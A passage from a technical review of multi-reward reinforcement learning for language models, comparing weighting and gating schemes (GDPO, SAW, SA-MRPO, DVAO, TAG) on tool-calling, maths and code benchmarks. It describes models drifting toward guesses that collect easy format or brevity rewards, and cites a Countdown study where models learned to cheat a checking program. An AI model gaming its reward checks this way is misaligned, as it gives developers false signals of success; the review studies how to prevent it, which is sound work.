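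The difference is clear in a group that GDPO handled badly, where four of eight responses are correct and one of the correct responses is the only one without tags. The table uses the batch shares above. For SAW and SA-MRPO, each method's two weights are scaled to add up to 2, as in GDPO.

| Response | Number | GDPO | SAW with GDPO | SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | DVAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with tags | 3 | +1.38 | +1.87 | +1.93 | +0.75 |
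| Correct, no tags | 1 | −1.65 | +1.25 | +1.57 | −0.45 |
| Wrong, with tags | 4 | −0.62 | −1.72 | −1.84 | −0.45 |

SAW and SA-MRPO now reinforce the correct answer without tags, while DVAO treats it the same as a wrong answer with tags. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* derives the exponent γ at which such a sign change happens. Here the missing tags contribute −2.65 and correctness +1.00, but correctness has 16 times as much room to improve (0.80 / 0.05). The sign changes at γ = ln(2.65) / ln(16) = 0.35, so an exponent of 0.25 would still penalise the correct answer.

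### Gains in tool calling

He and colleagues compared SAW with a method that requires more computation, from Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), who proposed two forms of dynamic reward weighting. The first multiplies all the rewards by a common factor that depends on whether the policy has reached a new best trade-off between them. The second calculates a separate gradient for each reward and gives more weight to rewards whose gradients align with the overall update. He and colleagues tested the second form because the first does not change the balance between rewards.

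The table shows accuracy on version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and the average time per training step.

| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 3B accuracy | 1.5B seconds per step | 3B seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% | 69 | 119 |
| GRPO with gradient-based weights | 33.41% | 35.60% | 180 | 344 |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% | 70 | 122 |
| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% | 72 | 124 |
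| GDPO with gradient-based weights | 33.93% | 36.43% | 186 | 357 |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% | 73 | 125 |

SAW raised GRPO's average score over four evaluations by about one point for the smaller model and less than a tenth of a point for the larger one. It raised GDPO's average by 0.2 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger. He and colleagues do not state how many times they trained each model, so these differences could be due to chance. SAW's saving in time is much clearer. It added less than 3% to the time per step, while the gradient-based method took more than twice as long because it needs an extra forward and backward pass for each reward.

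In this task, SAW mainly sped up format learning. Once the correctness reward levelled off, its coefficient of variation fell and SAW shifted weight to the format reward, which then plateaued earlier than under ordinary GRPO. SAW favors whichever reward varies more relative to its average, so it does not specifically protect correctness.

Jiang and colleagues report larger gains for DVAO on the same leaderboard, using a correctness reward that runs from 0 to 1. Compared with GRPO on the summed rewards, DVAO raised accuracy from 51.0% to 56.7% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 58.4% to 63.0% on Qwen2.5-7B. Correct formatting rose from 60.5% to 76.7% on the 3B model and from 76.4% to 79.2% on the 7B model. They do not give the number of training runs either. Since DVAO and summed GRPO rank the responses in each group identically, these gains must come from differences in update size or from chance.

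### Gains in mathematics and code

In mathematics, Jiang and colleagues rewarded a correct answer and a response within 4,000 tokens. Average accuracy over five tests was as follows.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 33.3% |
| GRPO, correctness only | 39.9% | 52.6% |
| GRPO, rewards added | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| Separate normalisation, no batch step | 38.8% | 45.4% |
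| GDPO | 13.4% | 14.7% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 47.5% |

DVAO was 3.2 and 1.2 points more accurate than GRPO trained on the summed rewards, and nearly all its responses stayed within the length limit. With the larger model, training on correctness alone was still five points more accurate than DVAO, but more than a third of its responses were too long.

Both models were far less accurate after GDPO training than before it, although the same method without the batch step did nearly as well as summed GRPO. The batch step only rescales the advantages, so the difference in accuracy suggests that the GDPO runs became unstable, not that separate normalisation gave the wrong balance. Liu and colleagues did not see this failure with their models.

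*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* compares SA-MRPO with GDPO on five mathematics tests in three set-ups. SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 of the 15 comparisons, with average gains of 1.1 to 1.8 points per set-up. The largest single gain was on AIME 2024, from 11.5% to 16.5%, but that test has only 30 problems. In a separate experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, average accuracy rose from 22.8% to 26.6%, while average length rose from 333 to 459 tokens. These results all come from one training run per configuration.

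In a more informative comparison with repeated runs, the same 7B model was trained on correctness and a length reward that began to fall at 1,024 tokens and reached zero at 2,048. The table gives average accuracy on four tests, with the standard deviation between runs, and average rewards on problems from DeepScaleR, the collection that supplied the training data. The DeepScaleR figures are from three runs per method.

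| Training | Test accuracy | Runs for test accuracy | Average tokens | DeepScaleR correctness | DeepScaleR length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | – | 2,212 | 0.327 | 0.419 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 3 | 487 | 0.448 | 0.997 |
| DVAO | 40.0% ± 2.2 | 3 | 508 | 0.452 | 0.996 |
| SAW with GDPO | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 3 | 855 | 0.510 | 0.927 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 2 | 856 | 0.533 | 0.923 |

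GDPO and DVAO pushed the length reward almost to its maximum but made the model less accurate on the tests. SAW and SA-MRPO reached a lower length reward but preserved more accuracy. SA-MRPO's lead of 2.5 points over SAW is not much larger than the variation between runs, but its lead on DeepScaleR is clearer. DVAO was no better than GDPO here, unlike in the results of Jiang and colleagues.

The average also hides a large loss on the hardest test, AIME 2024, where accuracy fell from 50.0% before training to 22.2% with GDPO and 28.3% with SA-MRPO. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9% with GDPO and 77.0% with SA-MRPO. Changing the weights reduced the damage from the length reward but did not remove its conflict with correctness on problems that need long solutions.

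Developers can partly control this trade-off with the exponent γ. Raising it from 0.25 to 1 increased correctness on DeepScaleR from 0.476 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.986 to 0.899. In a smaller study with one run per setting, average test accuracy peaked at γ = 0.5, but the averages for all four positive exponents were within 0.6 points of one another.

For code, the easy reward was for a program that ran without errors. Training with SA-MRPO led to programs that passed a larger share of test cases than training with GDPO on three of four problem sets, by 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points, and a smaller share on the fourth. But it also led to more programs with errors on three of the four sets.

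### When correctness is out of reach

SA-MRPO measures how far a reward is from its maximum, but the model may not be able to reach that maximum. If the model solves none of the problems in a batch, the correctness reward keeps its full weight but doesn't vary, so it gives the model nothing to learn from. All the advantages then come from the format reward, and the final standardisation scales them back to full size, however small the format weight was.

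A low but nonzero success rate causes a different problem. Suppose 2% of responses are correct, 95% have the tags, and successes are spread evenly over groups of eight. Correctness then varies within only 15% of groups. After SA-MRPO with γ = 1 discounts format, most advantages in the batch are close to zero, so the final step enlarges the rest. A lone correct response gets about +6.8 from its correctness, compared with +3.8 under GDPO and +2.65 under GRPO trained on correctness alone. The larger advantage helps if the response contains a good solution, but it reinforces a lucky guess equally.

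SAW and SA-MRPO also use one set of weights for the whole batch, so they cannot adjust to the difficulty of each problem. DVAO adjusts the weights for each group but does not protect correctness. In a group with no correct answer, the standard deviation of correctness is zero, so format receives all the weight.

SAW and SA-MRPO might also respond too late to prevent a collapse like those Li and colleagues observed. Before training, about 1% of Qwen3-4B's responses were short and 5% were correct. SAW would have given the brevity reward 68% of the weight, because it was earned less often than the correctness reward, and SA-MRPO would have weighted the two almost equally. Both rules would lower the weight on brevity once short answers became common, but by then the model might have stopped writing worked solutions. Li and colleagues tested neither rule, but their own self-adjusting weight failed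 in this way on the Qwen models. With a brevity reward, it did keep the accuracy of both Llama models above 0.60, compared with 0.77 after correctness-only training.

### When a reward is noisy

A noisy reward can look as though the model still has much to learn from it. Suppose a faulty checker rejects some correctly formatted responses at random, lowering the average format reward from 0.95 to 0.70 while correctness stays at 0.20. Format's share of the weight rises from 0.10 to 0.25 under SAW, from 0.06 to 0.27 under SA-MRPO with γ = 1, and from 0.35 to 0.53 under DVAO. Jiang and colleagues themselves warn that DVAO may give more weight to a badly designed reward whose variation is mostly noise, and that its estimates may be unreliable in groups of four or fewer.

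*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* tested this by setting the length reward to zero for a random share of responses while training Qwen2.5-3B. Without this corruption, training raised correctness by 9.9 to 11.7 percentage points. The table shows how many of those points each method lost.

| Method | 10% of length rewards corrupted | 30% of length rewards corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.2 | 5.9 |
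| SAW with GDPO | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| DVAO | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | −0.1 | 2.1 |

With 30% corruption, DVAO lost almost all of its gains from training, which fits the calculation above. SAW and SA-MRPO lost less than GDPO because they still gave the corrupted reward less weight than correctness. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences between SAW and SA-MRPO mean little.

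Very small fluctuations are a different kind of noise. In the earlier example, half the responses scored 0.900 and the rest 0.901, which produced full-sized advantages under GDPO. SAW and DVAO would give this reward almost no weight because its standard deviation is tiny. SA-MRPO uses only the average score, so with γ = 1 it would give the reward 11% of the total weight when paired with a correctness reward averaging 0.20. If the scores stayed around 0.300 instead, the reward would get 47%.

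SAW is also sensitive to where a reward's scale begins. If half the responses score 1.5 and half score 3 on the tool-calling correctness reward, the coefficient of variation is 0.33 when measured from zero. SAW requires measuring from the lowest possible score, −3, which lowers it to 0.14. The same differences between responses receive less weight because the scale includes very low scores that the model no longer gets.

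### When the model forgets a discounted format

A small weight on format also means a weak correction when the format begins to slip. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* works out when the first part of an update would make a discounted reward worse. Let $g_f$ and $g_c$ be the gradients for format and correctness. To a first approximation, the update lowers the format objective if

$$\tilde{w}_c\, g_f \cdot g_c < -\tilde{w}_f\, \lVert g_f \rVert^2$$

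If the gradients have equal length and equal weight, format cannot deteriorate, because its own gradient at least cancels the opposing part of the other. With SA-MRPO's weights of 0.05 for format and 0.80 for the other objective, and gradients still of equal length, format deteriorates when the angle between them exceeds about 94 degrees. The two objectives do not interfere at 90 degrees, so even a slight conflict is enough.

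If the share of responses with tags fell from 95% to 80%, SA-MRPO would raise the format weight from 0.05 to 0.20. This may stop the decline, but at a lower level than the model had already reached. The auxiliary rewards in the experiments followed this pattern. In ten of the 15 mathematics comparisons, SA-MRPO exceeded the length limit more often than GDPO, though never in more than 1.7% of responses. Two of the three set-ups included a format reward, but the paper does not report how often the trained models used the tags.

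How much the format degrades probably also depends on the parser. With a strict parser, the correctness reward keeps reinforcing the tags even when the separate format reward has almost no weight, because an answer without them earns nothing. This reinforcement is lost if a lenient parser also accepts untagged answers.

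## Rewarding format only when the answer is correct

Lowering the weight on format still leaves some reward for a wrong answer in the right format. A gate removes that reward by counting the auxiliary reward only when the response is correct. Li and colleagues propose a gate called Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), which kept correctness close to the level of correctness-only training in most of their experiments. However, the model learns nothing from a group with no correct answer, not even the format.

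### Payoffs for the four outcomes

The table compares three ways of combining a correctness reward and a format reward, each 0 or 1. Halving the sum gives all three rules the same maximum and does not change GRPO's advantages.

| Outcome | Half the sum | Minimum | TAG, gating weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

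The minimum rule gives each response the lower of its two rewards, so a correct response without the tags gets no reward. TAG gives the same response half the full reward.

In the earlier group of eight, the only correct response lacked the tags and four wrong responses had them. Summing the correctness and format rewards gives all five an advantage of +0.77. Under the minimum rule, every response earns 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the correct answer. With TAG, the correct response gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same as with the correctness reward alone.

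TAG teaches the format by comparing correct responses with each other. Suppose three responses are correct with tags, one is correct without them, and four are wrong with tags. Their advantages under TAG are +1.21, +0.13 and −0.94, respectively. With the summed reward, the correct response without tags has the same advantage as the wrong ones, −0.77.

The gate gives wrong responses no auxiliary reward, so it also rules out the condition that Yan and colleagues identified, in which correct responses average below the group mean because wrong ones collect more of that reward. A single correct response can still fall below the mean. If five responses are correct with tags, one is correct without them and two are wrong, the correct response without tags gets an advantage of −0.44, but the wrong ones now get −1.60.

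### Guesses and worked solutions

Li and colleagues' simplified model shows why the minimum rule is not enough. With the same values as before for the chance that a response earns both rewards (η = 0.1) and the chance that a worked solution is correct in the remaining cases (ρ = 0.9), the average rewards are:

| Response | Half the sum | Minimum | TAG, gating weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
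| Worked solution | 0.505 | 0.10 | 0.505 |

Under the minimum rule, a response gets credit only if it earns both rewards. The two kinds of response earn both equally often, so neither has an advantage, and whichever is more common at the start takes over. If no response can earn both, the model gets no reward.

TAG leaves the worked solution's average unchanged from the sum and removes most of the guess's. In general, for a correctness reward $R_P$ and auxiliary rewards $R_k$ with gating weights $\lambda_k$, the combined reward is

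$$R_{\text{TAG}} = R_P\,\frac{1+\sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1+\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

With one auxiliary reward, a correct response that misses it earns 1/(1 + λ). Setting λ to 0 gives training on correctness alone, while a very large λ approaches the minimum rule. The worked solution is ahead of the guess by

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{worked}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{guess}}] = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\rho}{1+\lambda}$$

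Theorem 2 in the paper states that, under TAG, the probability of a worked solution tends to 1 from any starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. It assumes that correctness is the priority reward, λ and ρ are above 0, and η is below 1. Like Theorem 1, in which guesses come to dominate under the summed reward, it describes average GRPO updates in the simplified model.

The proof follows that of Theorem 1 with the two actions exchanged. Unless the random draws give both responses the full reward, the guess earns 0 and the worked solution earns 1/(1 + λ) if it is correct. The worked solution therefore never earns less than the guess and sometimes earns more.

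Under the sum, one starting policy took 10,235 updates to become 99% guesses. Li and colleagues also ran the calculation from that policy under TAG, and it reached 99% worked solutions after 395 updates. λ does not affect which action the policy ends up favoring, although larger values slowed learning in every case they computed.

### Choosing which reward comes first

A developer who adds a format reward normally knows that correctness matters more. When the priority is less clear, Li and colleagues choose it by experiment. They train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved from the starting model, and give priority to the reward that moved it least. They then discard the copies and start the real training from the original model.

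They measure the movement by the reverse KL divergence per token:

$$\text{KL}_{\text{rev}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\big[\log \pi_T(y)-\log \pi_0(y)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}[\,|y|\,]}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi_T$ is the trained copy, and $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens. The responses come from the trained copy, so they include any new behavior it has learned. The forward divergence uses responses from the starting model, which almost never contain that behavior.

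For example, suppose the trained copy gives a fixed answer in 5% of its responses and otherwise behaves like the starting model, which gives that answer once in a million responses. Before dividing by length, the reverse divergence is at least 0.49, while the forward divergence is at most 0.05. If the starting model gave the answer only once in a trillion responses, the reverse divergence would be at least 1.18, and the forward divergence would still be at most 0.05.

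Li and colleagues tested eight pairings of an easy reward with one of the two Qwen models, and the method selected correctness in all eight. With the brevity reward on Qwen3-4B, the reverse divergence was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. The forward divergence was 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, so selecting by forward divergence would have led to brevity.

This method could easily make the mistake of prioritizing format over correctness. In the simplified model, training until every response earns a reward moves the policy by −ln *q*, where *q* is the initial probability of the rewarded behavior. If a model uses the tags 40% of the time and solves a problem 2% of the time, the movement is 0.92 for format and 3.91 for correctness. The method would prioritize format because it requires less movement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small movement does not guarantee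 that a reward matches the developer's goal, and their theorem assumes that the choice of reward was correct.

### How well the gate worked

Li and colleagues tested TAG with λ = 1 on the same conflicts that caused the earlier collapses. The table gives pass@4 on held-out problems. All of these models had scored 0.350 or lower when trained on the plain sum.

| Easy reward | Model | Correctness only | Minimum rule | TAG |
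|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer under 200 tokens | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.481 | 0.142 | 0.453 |
| Answer under 200 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 0.634 | 0.219 | 0.581 |
| Negative final answer | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.481 | 0.387 | 0.494 |
| Negative final answer | Qwen3-4B | 0.634 | 0.051 | 0.632 |
| Negative final answer | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.939 | 0.083 | 0.935 |
| Negative final answer | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.926 | 0.235 | 0.936 |
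| Program under 60 ms | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.325 | – | 0.355 |
| Program under 60 ms | Qwen3-4B | 0.593 | – | 0.595 |
| Program under 3 ms | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.325 | – | 0.335 |
| Program under 3 ms | Qwen3-4B | 0.593 | – | 0.585 |

In eight of the ten cases, TAG was better than correctness-only training or within 0.01 of it. The exceptions were the two runs with a brevity reward, where answers were shorter but less accurate. Qwen3-4B's responses averaged 175 tokens, 44% fewer than after correctness-only training, and the share that were both correct and short rose from 11.8% to 33.2%. Its single-attempt accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.8%.

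The gate did not stop the model from writing short wrong answers. With the gate, about 37% of Qwen3-4B's responses were short and wrong, compared with 8% after correctness-only training. TAG never rewards such a response, but a model that learns to be brief on problems it can solve may also be brief on problems that need more work.

Keeping responses short reduced accuracy more for the Llama models, which had to stay under 128 tokens. Single-attempt accuracy was 65.7% for the smaller model and 62.7% for the larger, compared with 76.6% for both after correctness-only training. Neither collapsed into bare guesses, but the self-adjusting weight from the previous section also kept both above 60%. On this task, the gate was therefore not clearly better than the self-adjusting weight, which failed on the Qwen models.

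Theorem 2 also assumes that guesses and worked solutions are equally likely to earn both rewards. If guesses are more likely to earn both, guessing could still earn more overall. On Qwen3-1.7B, 11.9% of bare guesses were both short and correct, compared with 4.3% of responses after correctness-only training. At λ = 1, the correctness-only model would still earn more under TAG than the guesses, 0.18 against 0.12. At λ = 4, it would earn only 0.10, less than the guesses.

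Li and colleagues trained this model with λ = 4, and it did not collapse. Its accuracy was 25.4%, compared with 28.2% at λ = 1. It earned an average of about 0.18 by finding more solutions that were both short and correct. Accuracy varied by less than three points across five values of λ between 0.25 and 4. Still, the calculation is a reason to avoid a very large λ, which would make TAG behave like the minimum rule.

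### A length reward for correct answers only

Liu and colleagues had already tested a gate on mathematics problems. Under their general rule, a response earns the easier reward only if its score on the harder one reaches a threshold. In their experiment, a response within 4,000 tokens earned the length reward only if its answer was correct. Adding this to the correctness reward gives a total of 0 for a wrong answer of any length, 1 for a correct answer over the limit, and 2 for a correct answer within it, so under GRPO the gate is the same as TAG with λ = 1.

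The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-7B with the ordinary and the gated length reward.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, ordinary | GRPO, gated | GDPO, ordinary | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6% | 94.1% | 93.2% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| AIME | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.3% | 53.1% | 57.7% |
| AMC | 82.9% | 83.8% | 82.9% | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| Minerva | 49.8% | 53.2% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 53.4% |
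| Olympiad Bench | 58.2% | 60.2% | 59.1% | 59.7% | 60.8% |

With GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the starting level. The share of AIME responses over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the 85.6% before training. With GRPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% but lowered accuracy by about a point on three of the other tests. The share of over-length responses rose from 2.1% to 29.2%.

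AIME has only 30 problems, so GDPO's gain of 4.6 points amounts to 1.4 problems. The training curves give some further support. With the gated reward, correctness fell only slightly early in training and then recovered, whereas the ordinary length reward caused a larger drop.

GDPO's separate normalisation gives brevity somewhat more influence under the gate, which may explain why its responses stayed shorter. Suppose half of a group's responses are correct and half of the correct ones are short. Under GRPO, the gap in advantage between short and long correct responses equals the gap between long correct responses and wrong ones. Under GDPO, the first gap is 1.15 times the second. This does not explain why GDPO was also more accurate.

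The gate also made the effect of the reward weights more predictable. As Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of the gated length reward from 1.0 to 0.25, the share of over-length responses rose steadily. With the ordinary length reward, intermediate weights had made little difference. A likely reason is that the gate stops groups with no correct answer from training the model to be brief, and in those groups the ordinary reward's weight has no effect under GRPO.

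### When correct answers become too short

A gated bonus for short answers can also shorten them so much that the model solves fewer problems. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with 16 rollouts per problem and a bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct answers. One run finished with 84.4% accuracy on MATH-500, down from 88.8% before training, while using 59% fewer tokens. A second run with a different random seed fell to 59.6% accuracy.

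The three runs that also adjusted the rewards of wrong answers for length did worse, and all of them collapsed, including one with a weight of only 0.01. The paper attributes this to groups with no correct answer, where responses differ mainly in length and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. But the printed formula for these runs deducts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires. Another run deducted reward for length from every response, right or wrong, and fell to 68.0%, so the general warning against adjusting wrong answers' rewards for length has better support than the explanation of those three runs.

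The same cancellation occurs when all 16 responses are correct and have the right format. They then differ only in the brevity bonus, so the shorter ones get full-sized positive advantages however small the bonus is. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time produces such a group 19% of the time. The gate therefore removes the pressure for brevity on problems the model always fails, but not on those it always solves.

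The paper's remedy, ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward), adjusts the bonus during training:

$$r = 1 + \alpha_t\, g(\ell/B_t) \quad \text{for a correct answer of length } \ell$$

The function *g* decreases as the response uses more of the token budget $B_t$. The budget is 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The weight $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.02. Each adjustment raises it by 2%, or lowers it by 5% if accuracy has fallen by at least two percentage points over the last 100 steps.

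ACOER reached 88.4% on MATH-500 with 62% fewer tokens than the untrained model, but accuracy on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The paper reports only one ACOER run, so we cannot tell whether ACOER prevents the collapse that occurred in one of the two fixed-bonus runs. GRPO cancels $\alpha_t$ in all-correct groups, so lowering it has almost no effect there.

ACOER requires a correct answer only for the brevity bonus. A response with a wrong answer can still earn a separate reward of 1 for valid reasoning tags and a boxed answer. This probably did little harm, because Qwen3-1.7B could already write reasoning in tags.

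### Gates for partly correct answers

Verma recommends multiplying the format reward by correctness instead of adding the two, so that a wrong answer gets no reward for its tags. Verma presents this as the remedy for runs where format reaches 1.0 and accuracy stays at zero, but gives no measurements of its effect on that problem.

For the search agent, Verma uses a smoother version, because the agent's answers can be partly correct. If *F* is the overlap between an answer and the reference, from 0 to 1, the reward is

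$$r = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,a, \qquad \sigma(F)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}$$

Here *a* is the weighted total of the other four parts of the agent's reward, three of which are penalties. The factor multiplying *a* is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an overlap of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. An almost correct answer therefore earns some credit for good conduct, and the reward doesn't jump at a threshold.

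This gate also cancels penalties when the answer is wrong. A wrong answer with malformed tool calls scores 0, the same as a wrong answer with valid ones. Large penalties can also make a perfect answer score lower than a wrong one, which happens when *a* is less than −1.37 and the perfect answer's score falls below 0. A developer who gates penalties therefore needs to limit their size.

Verma reports that adding the gate stopped the agent from sacrificing accuracy for good conduct. Without the gate, training did not collapse, but the agent performed worse. Of the completed variations on the reward's structure, a gate with a constant weight performed worst. Verma concludes that the gate improved the quality of learning but was not what prevented collapse. The comparison is only suggestive because it relies on single runs of one agent.

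*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) provides further evidence for smooth gates. It shows that multiplying rewards is equivalent to gating when correctness is 0 or 1. For continuous task rewards, the paper compared multiplication with gates that opened at a fixed threshold. Multiplication matched ordinary GRPO's task reward with shorter responses, while the threshold gates led to lower task rewards and very short responses.

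Multiplication can also withdraw reward from a response that passes a faulty correctness check. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a checking program's score with one from a discriminator, a second model trained to judge the responses. On a number-puzzle programming task called Countdown, models could easily learn to cheat the checking program, but the discriminator could detect the cheating. Adding the two scores still left some reward for cheating, while multiplying them reduced that reward to zero. On a bug-fixing task, the choice between adding and multiplying made little difference.

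### When no answer is correct

The main objection to a gate is that it does not help a model that cannot yet solve the task. In Li and colleagues' model, if η and ρ are both 0, every response earns 0 under TAG and the policy never changes. A separate format reward would at least teach the model the format. Verma likewise warns that a gate addresses the exploitation of easy rewards but can recreate the problem of a reward that stays at zero.

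A gate also teaches format slowly when correct answers are rare. Suppose the model uses the tags 40% of the time, equally often for right and wrong answers, and a lenient parser recognises correct answers without them. A lone correct response in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65 with or without the tags, so the reward does not favor using them. The gate favors tags only in groups that contain both tagged and untagged correct answers.

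| Groups of eight | Model solves 50% | Model solves 5% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer | 99.6% | 34% |
| Correct answers both with and without tags | 78% | 3% |
| Variation in a separate format reward | 98% | 98% |

At a 5% solve rate, a format reward given only for correct answers provides a comparison in 3% of groups, while one given regardless of correctness does so in 98%.

With a strict parser, gating the format reward adds nothing, because every answer the parser accepts already has the tags. The model has to solve the problem and use the format in the same response. At a 5% solve rate, that happens in only 2% of responses. A model that never produces the required format gets no reward, even when its reasoning is right.

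Gating the format reward on correctness therefore works only if the model already gets correct answers in a reasonable share of its groups and the parser can recognise them. It teaches the format only if some correct answers have the tags and some don't. An average solve rate of about 5% can be enough to begin, since Li and colleagues' Qwen models started at 5% to 7% and improved under TAG. But a tight token limit had lowered those starting rates, so the models were probably more capable than the rates suggest.

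*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) shows how little signal a strict pass/fail reward can leave. It compared several scoring rules on 6,000 responses generated in groups of six. Only 21 responses passed every requirement, so at least 979 of the 1,000 groups would have provided no training signal under a pass/fail reward. A rule that gave partial credit gave a positive reward to 62.2% of the same responses. Scaling the format reward by partial credit would therefore have allowed far more responses to earn some of it than requiring a full pass.

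*SCOPE-RL* (2026) instead trains the model in two stages. The first uses rewards that make correct answers easier to reach, and the second adds rewards for the quality of the reasoning that count only when the answer is correct. Average accuracy reached only 61.0% when the two stages were mixed from the start, and the paper concludes that the model needs the first stage before the second. Supervised training on worked examples is another way to prepare a model for rewards that depend on correctness.

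Developers can also reward format regardless of correctness and require a correct answer for every other reward. In *StructReward* (2026), correct format earns 0.10 and a correct final answer earns 0.25, while a larger reward for matching the reference reasoning steps requires a correct answer. Even this small format reward can help a model that hasn't learned the format, because its weight doesn't affect GRPO's updates in groups with no correct answer. The format reward remains risky if careful solutions break the format more often than guesses do.

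## Teaching the format first and making correctness easier to earn

A gate works only if the model already solves some of its problems and puts some of its correct answers in the right format. Developers can achieve this by teaching the format early or by helping the model earn the correctness reward more often. Teaching the format first helps because once every response earns the format reward, that reward no longer affects the advantages.

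### Supervised examples before reinforcement learning

Supervised training makes each token of complete written responses more likely, so the model does not have to produce the format by chance first. For the yes/no policy from the earlier section, a supervised example of "yes" moves θ by an amount proportional to 1 − p. At p = 0.01 that is 0.99, while the average GRPO step in groups of eight is only 0.026, because 92% of the groups contain no "yes". At the same learning rate, one supervised example moves the policy about 38 times as far as one group.

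A small set of examples can be enough to prepare a model for GRPO. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,107 solved problems before applying GRPO. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions and the researchers kept only the correct ones, so the examples taught reasoning as well as format.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured what such a warm-up adds. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to decide which of two responses is better without being swayed by irrelevant cues such as length or a confident tone. The warm-up used 100 examples for each type of cue. In GRPO, a correct verdict earned 1 point and a badly formatted one lost 0.5. In the table, "verdicts flipped" is the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when the researchers added a misleading cue, so lower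 is better. The other columns show agreement with the reference verdicts on four general tests.

| Training | Verdicts flipped | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 68.3% | 37.1% | 59.3% | 45.8% |
| Warm-up only | 26.4% | 68.8% | 41.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% |
| GRPO only | 12.7% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 58.9% | 58.0% |
| Warm-up without reasoning, then GRPO | 14.3% | 75.4% | 45.4% | 61.0% | 51.0% |
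| Warm-up with reasoning, then GRPO | 10.8% | 79.7% | 49.7% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Same, without the format reward | 13.6% | 77.9% | 42.9% | 63.4% | 60.9% |

Most of the improvement came from GRPO, and a warm-up with written reasoning added a little more. On every measure except RMB, a warm-up on verdicts alone did worse than no warm-up. The verdict-only examples taught the model to answer without reasoning first, so GRPO had fewer reasoned responses to reinforce.

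The same thing can happen with any narrow set of examples. Supervised training makes the demonstrated responses more likely and all others less likely, and GRPO can learn only from what the model still samples. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* linked overlong supervised training to runs in which most groups gave no learning signal. A developer who wants the warm-up mainly to teach the tags should end it once the model uses them reliably, and check that its answers to the same problem still differ.

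### A short first stage on format

Reinforcement learning can also teach the format in a separate first stage, if the model already produces it occasionally. This stage needs no written examples, but it should be short. In the earlier experiment with a half-billion-parameter model, rewarding only the tags taught the format within 20 steps, but the full run destroyed most of the model's accuracy. Keeping a small correctness reward in the first stage partly protects accuracy, because a correct tagged answer then scores higher than a wrong tagged one whenever a group contains both.

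The share of groups in which the format still varies is a reasonable guide to when to move on from format to correctness. With eight rollouts per group and failures spread evenly over the prompts, the format varies in 34% of groups when 95% of rollouts are correctly formatted, and in 8% when 99% are. Qian and colleagues got better results with a gradual switch, but there is little other evidence on how sharp it should be.

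An easier way to raise the starting rate is to write part of the format for the model. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) supplied the opening tag at the start of some responses and report that this sped up learning.

### More lenient checks

Lu, Huang and colleagues also gave partial credit for format. For a template with four tags, each tag that appeared exactly once earned 0.25. The checker ignored the order of the tags, but the model still learned the right order.

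Partial credit makes a rare format much easier to learn. Suppose the model writes each of four tags correctly 30% of the time, independently. All four are right in only 0.8% of responses, so with a pass/fail reward, 94% of groups of eight contain no success. If each tag earns credit separately, rewards vary within more than 99% of groups. In practice, tags tend to appear together, so the gain would be smaller.

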